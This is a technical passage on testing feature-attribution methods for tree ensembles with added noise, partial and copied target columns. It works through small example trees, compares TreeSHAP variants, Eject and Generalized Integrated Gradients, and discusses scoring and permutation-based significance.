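Keeping one form throughout matters because the form alone can affect credit. In the experiment by Merrill and colleagues, the noise column presumably had about as many distinct values as rows, while the copy of the target had two, so the conditions differed in more than informativeness. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* demonstrates the effect by adding two noise columns to the Titanic data, one with a different value for every passenger and one with only three values. The column with more values gets a much larger MDI score because it gives the trees more places to split. A binary column with *q* = 0.5, 0.75 and 1 avoids the problem, as does the uniform family. If software turns a categorical column into several yes-or-no columns, the experimenter should add up their credit, since a model can learn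 as much from the absence of a category as from its presence.

The number of added columns matters too. The linear task in *AGOP-IxG* has 5,000 rows and 20 columns, 15 of them pure noise. If each noise column got 1% of the credit, a reader would hardly notice any one of them, but together they would get 15%. Many noise columns can also force a model to use noise. A random forest that picks 4 of the 20 columns at random for each split would have only noise to choose from at 28% of its splits. With one noise column and the same five informative ones, it would pick two columns at a time, and at least one would always be informative.

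If the original columns already predict the label well, they limit how much accuracy a partial column can add. Suppose the coordinates predict the label with 90% accuracy on every row, and a binary column predicts it with 75% accuracy, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the odds are 9 to 1 for the coordinates' answer and 3 to 1 for the column's, so the best guess follows the coordinates. The column therefore never changes the predicted class, and accuracy stays at 90%. But it does change the probability of that class, which is 96% when the two agree and 75% when they disagree. A good model would therefore use the column on every row without gaining accuracy. This is why step 1 of the procedure measures the coordinates alone.

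The experimenter also has to decide how the column relates to the original ones. A noise column should be independent of the coordinates, which drawing fresh random numbers guarantees. Partial and full columns can't be independent of the coordinates, because both depend on the label. Within a single class, however, they should be, because otherwise it is hard to tell where the column's information comes from. Dependence also makes the test harder for attribution methods. Liu and colleagues varied the correlation between all pairs of columns and measured how closely each column's credit tracked the change in output when they replaced that column's value. Most methods did worse as the correlation rose, and LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the columns were almost perfectly correlated.

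More training data reduces some of these problems. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten columns and trained random forests and neural networks on between 100 and 5,000 rows. Permutation importance tended to rank two correlated columns above three independent ones that had slightly more weight. This error disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak, but it shrank and persisted at 5,000 rows when the correlation was strong. Small samples also make chance associations between a noise column and the target more likely, and even with 14,000 training rows, a tree has only about 440 per node, on average, when it makes its sixth and last round of splits.

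### Making the column necessary

A model doesn't have to use a copy of the target if the original columns work as well. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on images whose labels depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects in the centre. An attribution method that gave those objects no credit would have been right about the network but failed a test based on the design of the images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should set the model's weights by hand.

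Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar flaw in an earlier test with photographs of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. The model in that test was accurate on the backgrounds alone, so the earlier researchers concluded that correct attributions should highlight only the background. But Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on the same data could be accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together, so its accuracy on the backgrounds didn't show that it ignored the animals. Their solution, label reassignment, keeps ordinary training but weakens the original features until no model can do well without the added one.

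For two classes, the experimenter keeps each label with probability *r* and otherwise flips it, regardless of the inputs, then adds a feature that reveals the *new* label. On the two moons with *r* = 0.7, about 30% of the points would get the wrong moon's label, and the third column would hold each point's new label.

Suppose a model ignores the third column and its predictions match the original labels on a fraction *a* of the rows. On those rows it is right about the new label with probability *r*, and on the others with probability 1 − *r*. Its expected accuracy is

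$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-r) \;\le\; \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With *r* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.95, this comes to 68%, and even a model that recovered every original label would reach only 70%. A model with 99% accuracy on held-out rows must therefore be using the third column. With *r* = 0.5, the new labels are independent of the coordinates, so any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the column. With *r* = 1, the labels don't change, so a model could reach 100% without the column, and high accuracy no longer shows that the model uses it. For more than two classes, the experimenter draws each new label from a table of probabilities, and the highest accuracy possible without the column is the largest entry in the table.

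The ceiling applies to expected accuracy, so a model could exceed it by luck on a small test set. Zhou and colleagues bound that chance with the binomial distribution. If the ceiling is 70%, a model that ignores the column has about a 30% chance of scoring 72% or more on 200 rows, but less than a 1 in 2,000 chance on 6,000 rows. These figures are for a single model, so someone who trains a hundred models and keeps the best needs a wider margin.

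The proof also requires that the other features contain no information about the added one. Zhou and colleagues point out that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background. The rescaling leak described earlier would have the same effect in tabular data, because a model could exceed the ceiling using only the coordinates.

A model that beats the ceiling must rely on the added feature, but this doesn't show how much of the credit the feature should get. Zhou and colleagues work out a range with Shapley values, with the payoff defined as the accuracy a model can reach with a given set of features. With balanced labels, a perfect model has an accuracy of 1 whenever it has the added feature, at most *r* with only the original features, and 0.5 with no features. Averaging over the two orders in which the added and original features can be introduced gives the added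 feature at least 1.5 − *r* of the total credit, which is 80% for *r* = 0.7 and 100% for *r* = 0.5. With unchanged labels the minimum is 50%, the same even split that the conditional value function gives to two copies of the target. The range depends on this choice of payoff, so a method that assigns credit according to the model's formula could correctly report more. Zhou and colleagues found that popular attribution methods for images often fell outside this range.

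Label reassignment is less useful for a partial column. If a binary column matches the new label with probability *q*, and its errors are independent of the flips, the best possible accuracy is the larger of *q* and *r*. A column with *q* = 0.75 can raise a model's accuracy above the ceiling when *r* = 0.6 but not when *r* = 0.8, although a good model would use the column to estimate probabilities in both cases. The method can't help in the noise condition, because the column contains no information about the label.

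Flipping the labels also changes the task. A model trained on flipped labels differs from the one a bank or hospital wants to explain, and the contradictory labels give it more to memorise. Zhou and colleagues recommend the procedure as a "dry run" of an attribution method before anyone applies the method to the real model. In the original two-moons task, the labels are unchanged, so the experimenter has to inspect the trained models directly.

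### Checking the trained model

With a tree ensemble, the simplest check is to count the splits on the column. According to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, "get_score" with the importance type "weight" returns the number of times the trees split on each feature. If the count is zero, the model cannot be using the column, and any credit it gets comes from something else, such as the value function.

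A split count of zero shows that the model doesn't use the column, but a count above zero doesn't show how much the model depends on it. In the full condition, one split on the copy separates the classes completely, and XGBoost with its default settings gains nothing from splitting further. Each of the 25 trees would then have a single split, for a total of 25, and the model would depend entirely on the column. In the noise condition, the column might get a hundred splits, all deep in the trees and with little effect on any prediction.

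To measure how much the model uses the column, the experimenter can replace the column's values on held-out rows, for example by shuffling them, keep everything else fixed and compare the model's outputs before and after. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on a column as its expected loss after such a switch divided by its loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. The paper averages over all pairs of rows, giving each row the column value of every other row, rather than relying on one random shuffle. For a binary column, two model runs per row are enough, one with the column at 0 and one with it at 1.

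The ratio is misleading in the full condition. If shuffling the column raises one model's error rate from 0.1% to 50% and another's from 0.01% to 50%, their reliances are 500 and 5,000, although the two models depend on the column about equally. Fisher and colleagues note that one can use the difference in loss instead, which is the better choice here.

Loss is also the wrong measure in the noise condition, because the replacement values are as unrelated to the target as the originals. Expected accuracy on held-out rows therefore stays the same however heavily the model uses the column. The predictions do change, so the experimenter should count how many rows switch class and measure how far the scores move. The scores are needed because a model can use a column on every row without changing the predicted class, as in the example with 90% and 75% accuracy. If the column is a copy of a balanced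 target and the model simply outputs it, shuffling the column should switch about half of the predictions, and flipping every value should switch all of them.

Clark and colleagues ran a similar check on images by building new test data. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs after putting a watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so the watermark was a binary feature that carried 0.28 bit of information about the class. The networks had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same pattern, but only 0.79 when the watermark appeared on half of the pictures of each animal. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class had an AUC of 0.89 on both test sets. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows, without any attribution method, that the first group of networks had learned to use the watermark.

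Replacing values can create rows unlike any in the training data, such as a point deep in one moon with the other moon's label in the third column. Hooker and Mentch, for example, trained random forests on 200 points with two strongly correlated columns, only one of which affected the target. The forests' predictions hardly depended on the irrelevant column where there was data, but did depend on it in the empty corners, where one column is high and the other low. Shuffling moved many points into those corners, so the irrelevant column appeared to matter.

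Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose shuffling only the part of a column that the other columns cannot predict, after converting the values to a normal scale so that they stay within the observed range. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) calls the general approach conditional feature importance, which keeps the same model but draws new values that fit the rest of the row. Drawing values this way avoids impossible rows, but it would make the check nearly useless in the full condition. The coordinates almost determine the label, so a new value that fits them would almost always equal the original, and the predictions would hardly change even if the model used only the copy.

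Plain replacement is therefore the better test of whether a model uses the column at all. Borgonovo and colleagues themselves cite a result that a score based on unrestricted replacement is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. Their objection affects the size of the score more than whether it is above zero. An experimenter who finds a large effect can also run the conditional version to see how much of the effect remains on realistic rows.

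A large gap between training and held-out accuracy means that the model has overfitted, but it could have overfitted the coordinates rather than the noise column. Shuffling the noise column separately in each set helps to distinguish these cases. If the trees memorised accidents of that column, shuffling it lowers accuracy on the training rows and leaves it unchanged, on average, on the held-out rows. According to scikit-learn, a related reason why both random columns in its Titanic example get MDI scores above zero is that MDI uses statistics from the training set.

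### Why retraining does not answer the question

Deleting the column, training again and measuring the fall in accuracy can understate how much the original model uses the column. *Semi-knockoffs* defines this measure, called leave-one-covariate-out, as the loss of a model trained without the column minus the loss of the model trained with it. Suppose the full-condition model uses only the third column, and a model trained on the coordinates alone is right 98% of the time. The measure is then only 2 percentage points, because the second model can use the coordinates instead.

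Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance" because it describes how well the training procedure can do with and without the column, not how much either model relies on it. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to benchmarks that remove highly ranked features and retrain. If a model uses only x₁, and a new model does equally well with x₂, such a benchmark would wrongly penalize an attribution method for crediting x₁.

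Hooker and Mentch nevertheless recommend retraining over shuffling, since a retrained model makes its predictions on rows that resemble its training data. Retraining is a reasonable way to answer their question, which is which columns matter for predicting the target. They also describe a variant that shuffles the column in the training data before fitting the new model, which keeps the number of columns the same. In a nuisance-feature test, this variant measures well how much accuracy the column adds. To find out whether the model being explained uses the column, the experimenter still has to change the column's values in that model's input.

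## Computing attributions for tree ensembles

Once an experimenter knows that the model uses the added column, they can measure how much credit the column gets. The usual tool for tree ensembles is TreeSHAP, which has path-dependent and interventional versions. These differ in how they estimate the model's output when some columns are unknown. Path methods, such as Generalized Integrated Gradients, follow a line from one row to another and never treat a column as unknown. All three can give different attributions even for a tree with two splits.

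### A tree small enough to work by hand

Suppose the table has a coordinate x and an added column z, and the model is a single tree. The tree asks whether z is above 0 and outputs 0 if it isn't. If it is, the tree asks whether x is below 0, and outputs 1 if so and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore 1 only when z is high and x is low. The 100 training rows are spread like this:

| | x low | x high |
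|---|---|---|
| z high | 27 | 39 |
| z low | 33 | 1 |

These counts come from an example in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), but the outputs here are simpler. The row to explain has low x and high z, so the model outputs 1. The average output over the training rows is 0.27, which leaves 0.73 to divide between the two columns.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP computes the value function by walking down the tree. When the tree asks about a known column, the walk follows the row's answer. When it asks about an unknown column, the walk takes both branches and weights each one by the fraction of training rows that took it. The result is a sum over the leaves:

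$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \prod_{u} w_u(S)$$

Here *c*_ℓ is the output at leaf ℓ, and the product runs over the questions *u* on the way to that leaf. If *u* tests a known column, *w*ᵤ is 1 if the row's answer leads towards the leaf and 0 otherwise. If the column is unknown, *w*ᵤ is the fraction of training rows at that node that went towards the leaf.

If only x is known, the walk splits at the question about z. The low-z branch, with 34 of the 100 training rows, gives 0. The high-z branch, with the other 66, leads to the question about x, where the row's low x gives 1, so the value is 0.66. If only z is known, the walk takes the high-z branch to the question about x and splits there. Of the 66 training rows at that node, 27 have low x, so the value is 27/66, or 0.41.

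Interventional TreeSHAP uses the marginal value function, which fills in the unknown columns from a set of background rows. Here, the background is the same 100 training rows. If only x is known, 66 of these rows supply a high z, so the value is again 0.66. If only z is known, 60 supply a low x, so the value is 0.60.

| Known columns | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.27 | 0.27 |
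| x only | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| z only | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ when only z is known, because the path-dependent walk counts only the rows that reached the question about x, and low x is rarer among those rows than in the whole table. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* uses a similar tree to argue that the interventional version is more accurate because it can estimate such fractions from the full training set.

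Averaging over the two orders gives x a path-dependent credit of ½[(0.66 − 0.27) + (1 − 0.41)] = 0.49, and z gets the remaining 0.24. The interventional credits are 0.395 for x and 0.335 for z. The added column, z, therefore gets 33% of the total credit in the path-dependent version and 46% in the interventional version.

A path method divides the difference in model output between this row and one reference row among the columns. Suppose the reference has x above 0 and z below 0, so the model outputs 0 for the reference and 1 for the row. Along the straight line from the reference to the row, the output stays at 0 until x has fallen below 0 and z has risen above 0. The column that crosses 0 later therefore causes the whole jump and gets all the credit. If the row is at x = −0.5, z = 0.5 and the reference is at x = 0.5, z = −0.25, then z crosses a third of the way along and x crosses halfway,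 so x gets 1 and z gets 0. If the reference is instead at x = 0.25, z = −0.5, the order reverses, so z gets 1 and x gets 0.

### Two trees that make the same predictions

Suppose the tree instead split on x first, and on z only if x was low. It would still output 1 when x is low and z is high, and 0 otherwise, so no test of its predictions could distinguish it from the original tree. But path-dependent TreeSHAP gives it a different explanation. With only x known, the value is now 27/60 = 0.45, and with only z known it is 0.60.

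| Method | Credit for x | Credit for z |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree asks about z first | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about x first | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.395 | 0.335 |

This is the main point of the example by Filom and colleagues. In their version, the two trees rank the columns in opposite orders for at least 27% of the data. The interventional credits cannot differ in this way, because they depend only on the model's outputs. Filom and colleagues also chose the outputs so that the two possible first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria. I calculate from their formula that the variance left after the first split is about 0.160 for one tree and 0.158 for the other.

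Changing a handful of training rows could therefore change which tree the algorithm builds, and so which column looks more important. More data doesn't help, because the fractions settle at fixed values that still differ between the trees. The 2024 paper *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* gives another such pair of trees, in which one column's path-dependent credit is positive in one and negative in the other.

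The path-dependent version was originally meant to estimate conditional Shapley values, but the small example shows that it doesn't. In the tree that splits on z first, the value for x alone (0.66) is the marginal one, while the value for z alone (0.41) is the conditional one. In the other tree, the reverse is true. The path-dependent credits therefore mix marginal and conditional values in a way that depends on the order of the splits.

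Filom and colleagues note that the two versions agree when all the columns are independent. In the nuisance-feature test, the difference between them should therefore matter most in the partial condition, where the added column is related to the coordinates and the trees are likely to use all three. In the full condition, if every tree has only one split, on the copy, both versions give the copy all the credit.

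The path-dependent version is still used because it is fast and needs no background data. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), it remains more widely used in practice than the interventional version, despite its inconsistency. The obvious way to compute the interventional version, as *Woodelf++* (2026) describes, is to pair every explained row with every background row. Explaining 6,000 held-out rows against 14,000 training rows this way requires 84 million pairs. The Woodelf algorithm processes the explained and background rows separately, so its computation grows with the sum of their numbers instead of the product.

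Many users take a smaller background instead. Filom and colleagues cite the TreeSHAP documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows and note that the variance of the estimate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of rows. In the small example, a random background of 100 rows would estimate the value of 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.05, and 1,000 rows would reduce that to about 0.015. With only three columns, an experimenter can also compute all eight values of *v* without the special algorithms and use them to check the software.

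### Credit from branches the row never visits

Both versions of TreeSHAP explore branches that the explained row does not take. Campbell and colleagues think a column should get credit for a row only if the tree tests it on that row's path, so they propose an alternative called Eject. Eject follows the row's path, stops at the first split on an unknown column, and returns the prediction that node would have made if it had been a leaf.

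In the tree that splits on z first, if only x is known, the walk stops at the root, where the average output is 0.27. If only z is known, it goes one step further, to a node where the average is 0.41. For the row with low x and high z, Eject therefore gives x about 0.30 and z about 0.43, while path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks x above z in the same tree. A column that isn't on the row's path can't change where the walk stops, so its credit is exactly zero.

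Campbell and colleagues simulated data with 200 informative and 200 uninformative columns, trained random forests on 240 rows, and explained the predictions for 60 new rows. TreeSHAP credited columns that played no part in a row's prediction, and it gave more of this credit to informative columns than to uninformative ones. In a further simulation, with 13 columns, they compared TreeSHAP with Eject. Eject gave more credit in the direction of the prediction to the least informative columns than TreeSHAP did, and less to the most informative ones.

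They suggest that splits on a noise column push predictions in different directions in different parts of a forest. TreeSHAP averages over more of those splits, so more of their effects cancel. If that is right, Eject could do worse than TreeSHAP in the noise condition because it stays closer to what the trees did with each row.

The differences were also large on medical data. Campbell and colleagues trained a forest of 10,000 trees on the activity of 12,770 genes in 295 breast cancer patients, and it predicted two-year disease-free survival with 68% accuracy in 380 others. The TreeSHAP credit for genes off a patient's path could be as large as the average credit over all genes. In a boosted model of the same data, TreeSHAP identified one gene as driving a patient's prediction, while Eject gave that gene very little credit. The path-dependent and interventional versions of TreeSHAP gave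 nearly identical results in their experiments, so the disagreement that Filom and colleagues constructed between these versions need not be large in a typical ensemble.

Eject has the same weakness as path-dependent TreeSHAP because its credits depend on how a tree's splits are arranged. Filom and colleagues show this with two trees that have the same splits in a different order. Switching from one tree to the other reverses Eject's feature ranking on about a quarter of the data.

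No refinement of Eject could avoid the problem, because any additive method that gives zero credit to untested columns must explain the two small trees differently, even though they compute the same function. For the one training row with high x and low z, both trees output 0, which is 0.27 below the average. The tree that splits on z first never tests x for this row, so z must get the whole −0.27, while the tree that splits on x first never tests z, so x must get it. We therefore have to choose between explaining the function and explaining the particular tree that computes it.

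### How Generalized Integrated Gradients works

Generalized Integrated Gradients, the method that Merrill and colleagues tested on the two moons, also depends only on the model's outputs, but it looks at them along a line. For a tree ensemble the steps are:

1. Choose a reference row *s* and the row to explain *e*, and draw a straight line from *s* to *e*.
2. Collect every threshold in every tree. The line crosses a threshold *t* on column *i* at the fraction α = (*t* − *sᵢ*)/(*eᵢ* − *sᵢ*) of its length, if that lies between 0 and 1.
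3. Evaluate the model just before and just after each crossing.
4. Give the change in output to the column whose threshold the line has crossed.
5. If the line crosses thresholds on several columns at the same point, divide the change between those columns by the Shapley formula.
6. Add up the changes for each column.

For step 5, suppose the line reaches thresholds on two columns at once. The output is *o* before either crossing, *a* if only the first column crosses, *b* if only the second does, and *c* if both do. The first column gets ½(*a* − *o*) + ½(*c* − *b*). In the small tree, with a reference at x = 0.5, z = −0.5, the line crosses both thresholds at its halfway point. Here *o* = *a* = *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, so each column gets ½.

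Merrill and colleagues found that at most a few crossings in a thousand involved several columns. Such crossings would be more common in a table with many yes-or-no columns, because every such column that changes crosses a threshold of 0.5 at the same point, exactly halfway along the line.

The method also handles models with smooth parts, such as a neural network that combines the scores of several tree ensembles. Between jumps, it adds up the gradient along the line, as ordinary integrated gradients does.

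Averaging over many references brings the method close to interventional TreeSHAP. In the small example, each of the 100 training rows serves as the reference in turn. For 27 of them, the output doesn't change. For 33, only z has to cross its threshold, so z gets 1, and for 39, only x does, so x gets 1. The last row differs in both columns, and the credit goes to one of them or is split between them. The average credit is therefore between 0.39 and 0.40 for x, and between 0.33 and 0.34 for z. Interventional TreeSHAP always divides the last row's credit equally, which gives 0.395 and 0.335. The two methods give different attributions only for references that differ from the explained row in several relevant columns, but in an ensemble with hundreds of splits, most references probably do.

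### The ovals and the claim to be the only correct method

Merrill and colleagues compared their method with TreeExplainer on points drawn uniformly from two overlapping ovals. An XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth 6 predicted which oval each point came from, though no model can do better than chance in the overlap. They plotted each point's credit for one coordinate against its credit for the other. The credits from their method fell into three groups, one for each oval and one for the overlap. These credits were also closer than TreeExplainer's to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the labels Merrill and colleagues gave the three regions. They concluded that their method captures structure in the model's scores that SHAP misses.

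The ovals are weak evidence for this. Both methods are additive, so a point's two credits must sum to its score minus either the reference point's score or the average score. If the model scores the three regions differently, these sums must differ between regions under either method. The methods can divide a score differently between the two coordinates, but the ovals provide no correct division to compare them against. Merrill and colleagues also don't specify the reference point or say whether both methods explained the same output. They cite the 2018 paper that introduced path-dependent TreeSHAP, so they probably compared their method with that version.

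They also make a stronger, mathematical claim that Generalized Integrated Gradients is "the only correct method, under a small set of reasonable axioms" for models that mix jumps and smooth parts. Several of the axioms also appear in Shapley's theorem, including the rules about totals, sums of models and ignored columns. Others require that a column with the same value in both rows gets no credit, and that swapping the two rows reverses the sign of every credit.

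The axiom that excludes Shapley values requires the credits to depend only on the model's behaviour close to the line. Interventional Shapley values with a single reference row satisfy the other requirements just listed, but they evaluate the model at combinations of the two rows' values, which usually lie far from the line. Anyone who rejects this axiom has no reason to accept the method as the only correct one.

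There are good reasons to reject it. In the small tree, when z crosses first, it gets no credit, although lowering z alone in the explained row would change the output from 1 to 0. A slight shift in the reference can also reverse the order of the crossings and move all the credit from one column to the other. Interventional Shapley values give each column half the credit for both of the references used earlier. The line doesn't avoid unrealistic rows either, since it passes through values such as 0.3 when a yes-or-no column is 0 in one row and 1 in the other.

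The axioms as printed also contradict one another. Suppose the model outputs x₁ + x₂, and between the two rows x₁ rises by 3 and x₂ by 1. The axioms about sums and ignored columns require credits of 3 and 1, but the symmetry axiom requires equal credits because swapping the two columns never changes the model's output. The contradiction disappears if the symmetry axiom applies only when the two columns also have equal values in each row, which is presumably what the authors meant.

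Merrill and colleagues say that their method, unlike Shapley values, involves no arbitrary choices. That claim is fair when someone asks why one loan applicant scored lower than another, because both rows are given. It is less fair for a plot of thousands of moon points, because the experimenter has to choose what to compare them with.

### What to fix before the test and report after it

Changing only the value function moved the added column's share in the small tree from 33% to 46%, and Eject would make it 60%. Experimenters should therefore choose the value function before seeing any results, and shouldn't rely on the software's defaults. Campbell and colleagues reported in 2021 that the SHAP library used the interventional version by default when the user supplied a reference set, so leaving out that argument could change the method.

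The background data can matter even more. Interventional TreeSHAP would give z all the credit if the background for the small tree contained only the 33 rows with low x and low z, and none if it contained only the 39 rows with high x and high z. A random sample of the training rows avoids such extremes. All three conditions should use the same background rows, with only the added column changed.

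A path method needs an equally careful choice of reference point. In the full condition, a model that relies only on the copy has one output for each class. With a single reference from class 0, every class 0 row has the same output as the reference, so the added column's share is undefined because there is no credit to divide. Averaging over references from both classes solves this.

The experimenter also has to choose whether to attribute the model's log-odds, which in a two-class boosted model is the raw sum of the trees, or its probability. Suppose z adds 4 to a row's log-odds and x adds 2, starting from a reference with log-odds of 0. Then z gets 67% of the credit in log-odds but 60% in probability, because the S-shaped function that converts log-odds to probability flattens out, so z adds little once x has already made the prediction confident. Changing the output scale can also change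 how features rank. When Merrill and colleagues converted a neural network's scores for forest cover into ranks, the vertical distance to water rose from ninth to fifth among the inputs.

The explained rows can come from the training set or the held-out set. TreeSHAP doesn't use a row's label, so a noise column may get a similar amount of absolute credit in both. But if the trees have fitted chance associations between the noise column and the labels, the column's credit tends to point towards the true class on training rows but not on held-out rows. Corrections based on out-of-bag rows use this difference. Held-out rows are the better default, with training rows as a comparison.

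Sarpong and Commey's proposed ten-item checklist for reporting additive attributions covers most of these settings. The right-hand column below shows example entries for a two-moons test with interventional TreeSHAP.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | XGBoost, 25 trees of depth 6, log-odds of class 1 |
| Features and display | three columns, signed credit for each row |
| Reference or background | 1,000 random training rows, the same in every condition |
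| Value function | interventional |
| Path or sampling of column sets | exact, all eight sets |
| Axioms satisfied | Shapley's four, and equal credit for models with equal outputs |
| Approximation and randomness | spread over repeated backgrounds and training seeds |
| Sanity check | credit after retraining on shuffled labels |
| Faithfulness or stability | match between credit and the change in output after replacing a column |
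| Known failure modes | unrealistic rows where the added column and coordinates conflict |

For this purpose, the checklist lacks an item on whether the explained rows were in the training set, so the experimenter should add that to the entry on the model. An entry can also easily mislead. Sarpong and Commey's own example, a credit-risk model with 14 columns, lists 1,000 reference samples and then reports an exact computation with no sampling error. The computation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another sample would give somewhat different credits.

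They also recommend a procedure for when two methods disagree. Researchers should check that both methods explain the same output and features, compare their value functions and references, and measure any approximation error. Researchers should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. The ovals comparison doesn't give enough detail for a reader to do these checks.

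## Scoring the result, and how published benchmarks do it

A two-moons test with 6,000 held-out rows and three columns produces 18,000 credits per condition. Merrill and colleagues plotted their credits and left readers to judge the plots by eye. Comparing methods or repeating the test a hundred times requires summarizing the credits in a single number, and the choice of summary can determine which method looks better.

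### What each score hides

Credit share is the most direct score. For one row, it is the absolute credit of the added column z divided by the sum of the absolute credits of all columns:

$$s_z = \frac{|\phi_z|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

For a whole dataset, one can either average these shares or divide z's total absolute credit by the total for all columns. Averaging gives every row equal weight, even a row with almost no credit to divide. Suppose z gets a credit of 0.1 on each of two rows, while the other columns together get 0.1 on the first row and 9.9 on the second. The shares are 50% and 1%, which average 25.5%, but z has only about 2% of the total credit.

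Shares also don't show the total amount of credit, because they always add up to 100%. If a model has learned nothing, a noise column can have a large share even though the total is almost zero. An even split gives each column 33% in a table of three columns and 5% in a table of twenty, so a share means little without the number of columns.

The added column's rank doesn't show how much its credit differs from that of the other columns. A noise column ranked last of three could have anything from 0 to 33% of the credit, and a random ranking would put it last a third of the time. With several informative columns, benchmarks often use top-*k* precision, the fraction of the *k* most credited columns that belong to the true top *k*. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025), which describes a model for tables with very many columns, uses a similar score but also compares the average importance of informative and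 noise columns, which shows how far apart they are.

The AUC, often used to score classifiers, can also score attributions. For attributions, it is the probability that a randomly chosen informative column gets more credit than a randomly chosen noise column. It suits tables with many noise columns, such as the random-forest simulations with 45 of them, but it also ignores how much credit each column gets. With two informative coordinates and one noise column, a single ranking without ties can only score 0, 0.5 or 1.

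The last common score is the correlation between a method's credits and a computed true attribution. Liu and colleagues used it in their 2021 benchmark, XAI-Bench, where they knew the distribution of the data and could calculate exact conditional Shapley values. The correlation with the true values was 0.004 for random credits, 0.81 for SHAP, and 0.93 for SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for dependent columns. breakDown came last on this score, at −0.13, but first on another score in the same table. Adding the same constant to every column's credit doesn't change the correlation, so a method can give noise a good deal of credit and still correlate perfectly with the truth.

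The invented example below has three informative columns and two noise columns, with credits in per cent.

| | Informative columns | Noise columns | Noise share | Best rank of a noise column | AUC | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True credit | 50, 30, 20 | 0, 0 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Method A | 30, 22, 18 | 16, 14 | 30% | 4th | 1 | 0.97 |
| Method B | 60, 35, 1 | 4, 0 | 4% | 3rd | 0.83 | 0.92 |

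Method A gives the noise columns more than seven times as much credit as method B, but does better on the other three scores. Credit share is the natural main score for the nuisance-feature test because "none, some, all" is a prediction about amounts of credit.

### How much credit does noise normally get?

The ideal credit share in the noise condition is zero, but an average of absolute values is positive unless every credit is exactly zero, because positive and negative credits don't cancel. According to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), the absolute values of SHAP estimates follow a folded normal distribution when the estimates are normal. For normally distributed credits with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Suppose the noise column's credits have a standard deviation of 0.05 in log-odds and the two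 coordinates average an absolute credit of 1 each. The noise column then gets 0.04/2.04, or about 2%, of the credit. Explaining more rows makes the estimate of this share more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

An experimenter can find out whether 2% is a lot by measuring what the same method gives to a column with the same values and no information:

1. Compute the credit share of the added column in the original model.
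2. Shuffle the column across all rows, leaving the labels and the other columns alone.
3. Train a new model with the same settings and a new seed, and compute the share in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 shuffled shares.
5. Count the shuffled shares that are at least as large as the original one. If there are *b* of them, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/101.

The retraining is essential. If a model outputs z, shuffling z in the rows being explained leaves z's absolute credit as large as before, because the model still relies on whatever the column contains.

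Suppose the five largest of the 100 shuffled shares are 3.4%, 3.1%, 3.0%, 2.8% and 2.6%, and the p-value threshold is 0.05. An added column with a share of 2.7% has four shuffled shares above it, so its p-value is 5/101, or 0.0495, and it narrowly counts as more than noise. A column with a share of 2.59% has at least five above it, so its p-value is at least 6/101, or 0.059, and it doesn't pass. The comparison level is therefore 2.6%.

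*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. The plain fraction *b*/100 only estimates the p-value, and a test that ignores the error in this estimate raises too many false alarms. With 100 shuffles, the plain fraction would let through 5.9% of pure noise columns at a 5% threshold and 2% at a 1% threshold. Testing many columns is a separate source of false alarms. If an experimenter tests 15 independent noise columns at the 5% level, at least one will pass more than half the time.

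The comparison level cannot by itself show that a method handles noise well. In the noise condition, the original column is one more random arrangement, so its share exceeds the comparison level about 5% of the time under any attribution method. A method that gives every noise column 30% of the credit would exceed it as often as one that gives 2%. The experimenter should report the typical shuffled share as the result for this condition. The comparison level is more useful in the partial condition, where a share below it means that the method can't distinguish the added column from noise. If freshly generated noise columns exceed it much more often than 5% of the time, the construction is probably at fault, for example because the "noise" is a suppressor.

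*Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* (Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak, 2017) compares some of the variants of this procedure used in feature selection, which decides which columns to keep in a model. Boruta adds a shuffled copy of every column and keeps the columns that repeatedly score higher than the best copy. Two others shuffle the outcome instead, which preserves the correlations between columns. Shuffling the outcome would set the level far too high for credit shares on the widened two-moons table, because all three columns would then be noise and each would get about a third of the credit.

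*Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) adds a single random column, retrains with a new one each time, and compares every original column with the random column's *average* absolute SHAP value. A noise column beats that average about half of the time in one run, so by default a column must beat it in every run, starting with ten runs. However, all the runs draw on the same rows, so a column that is associated with the labels by chance can pass every run. In simulations with 5,000 rows, the procedure still accepted few noise columns. Its main failure was missing informative columns. With 500 columns, 450 of them informative, it found only about 38% of the informative ones.

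### Benchmarks that take the truth from the data

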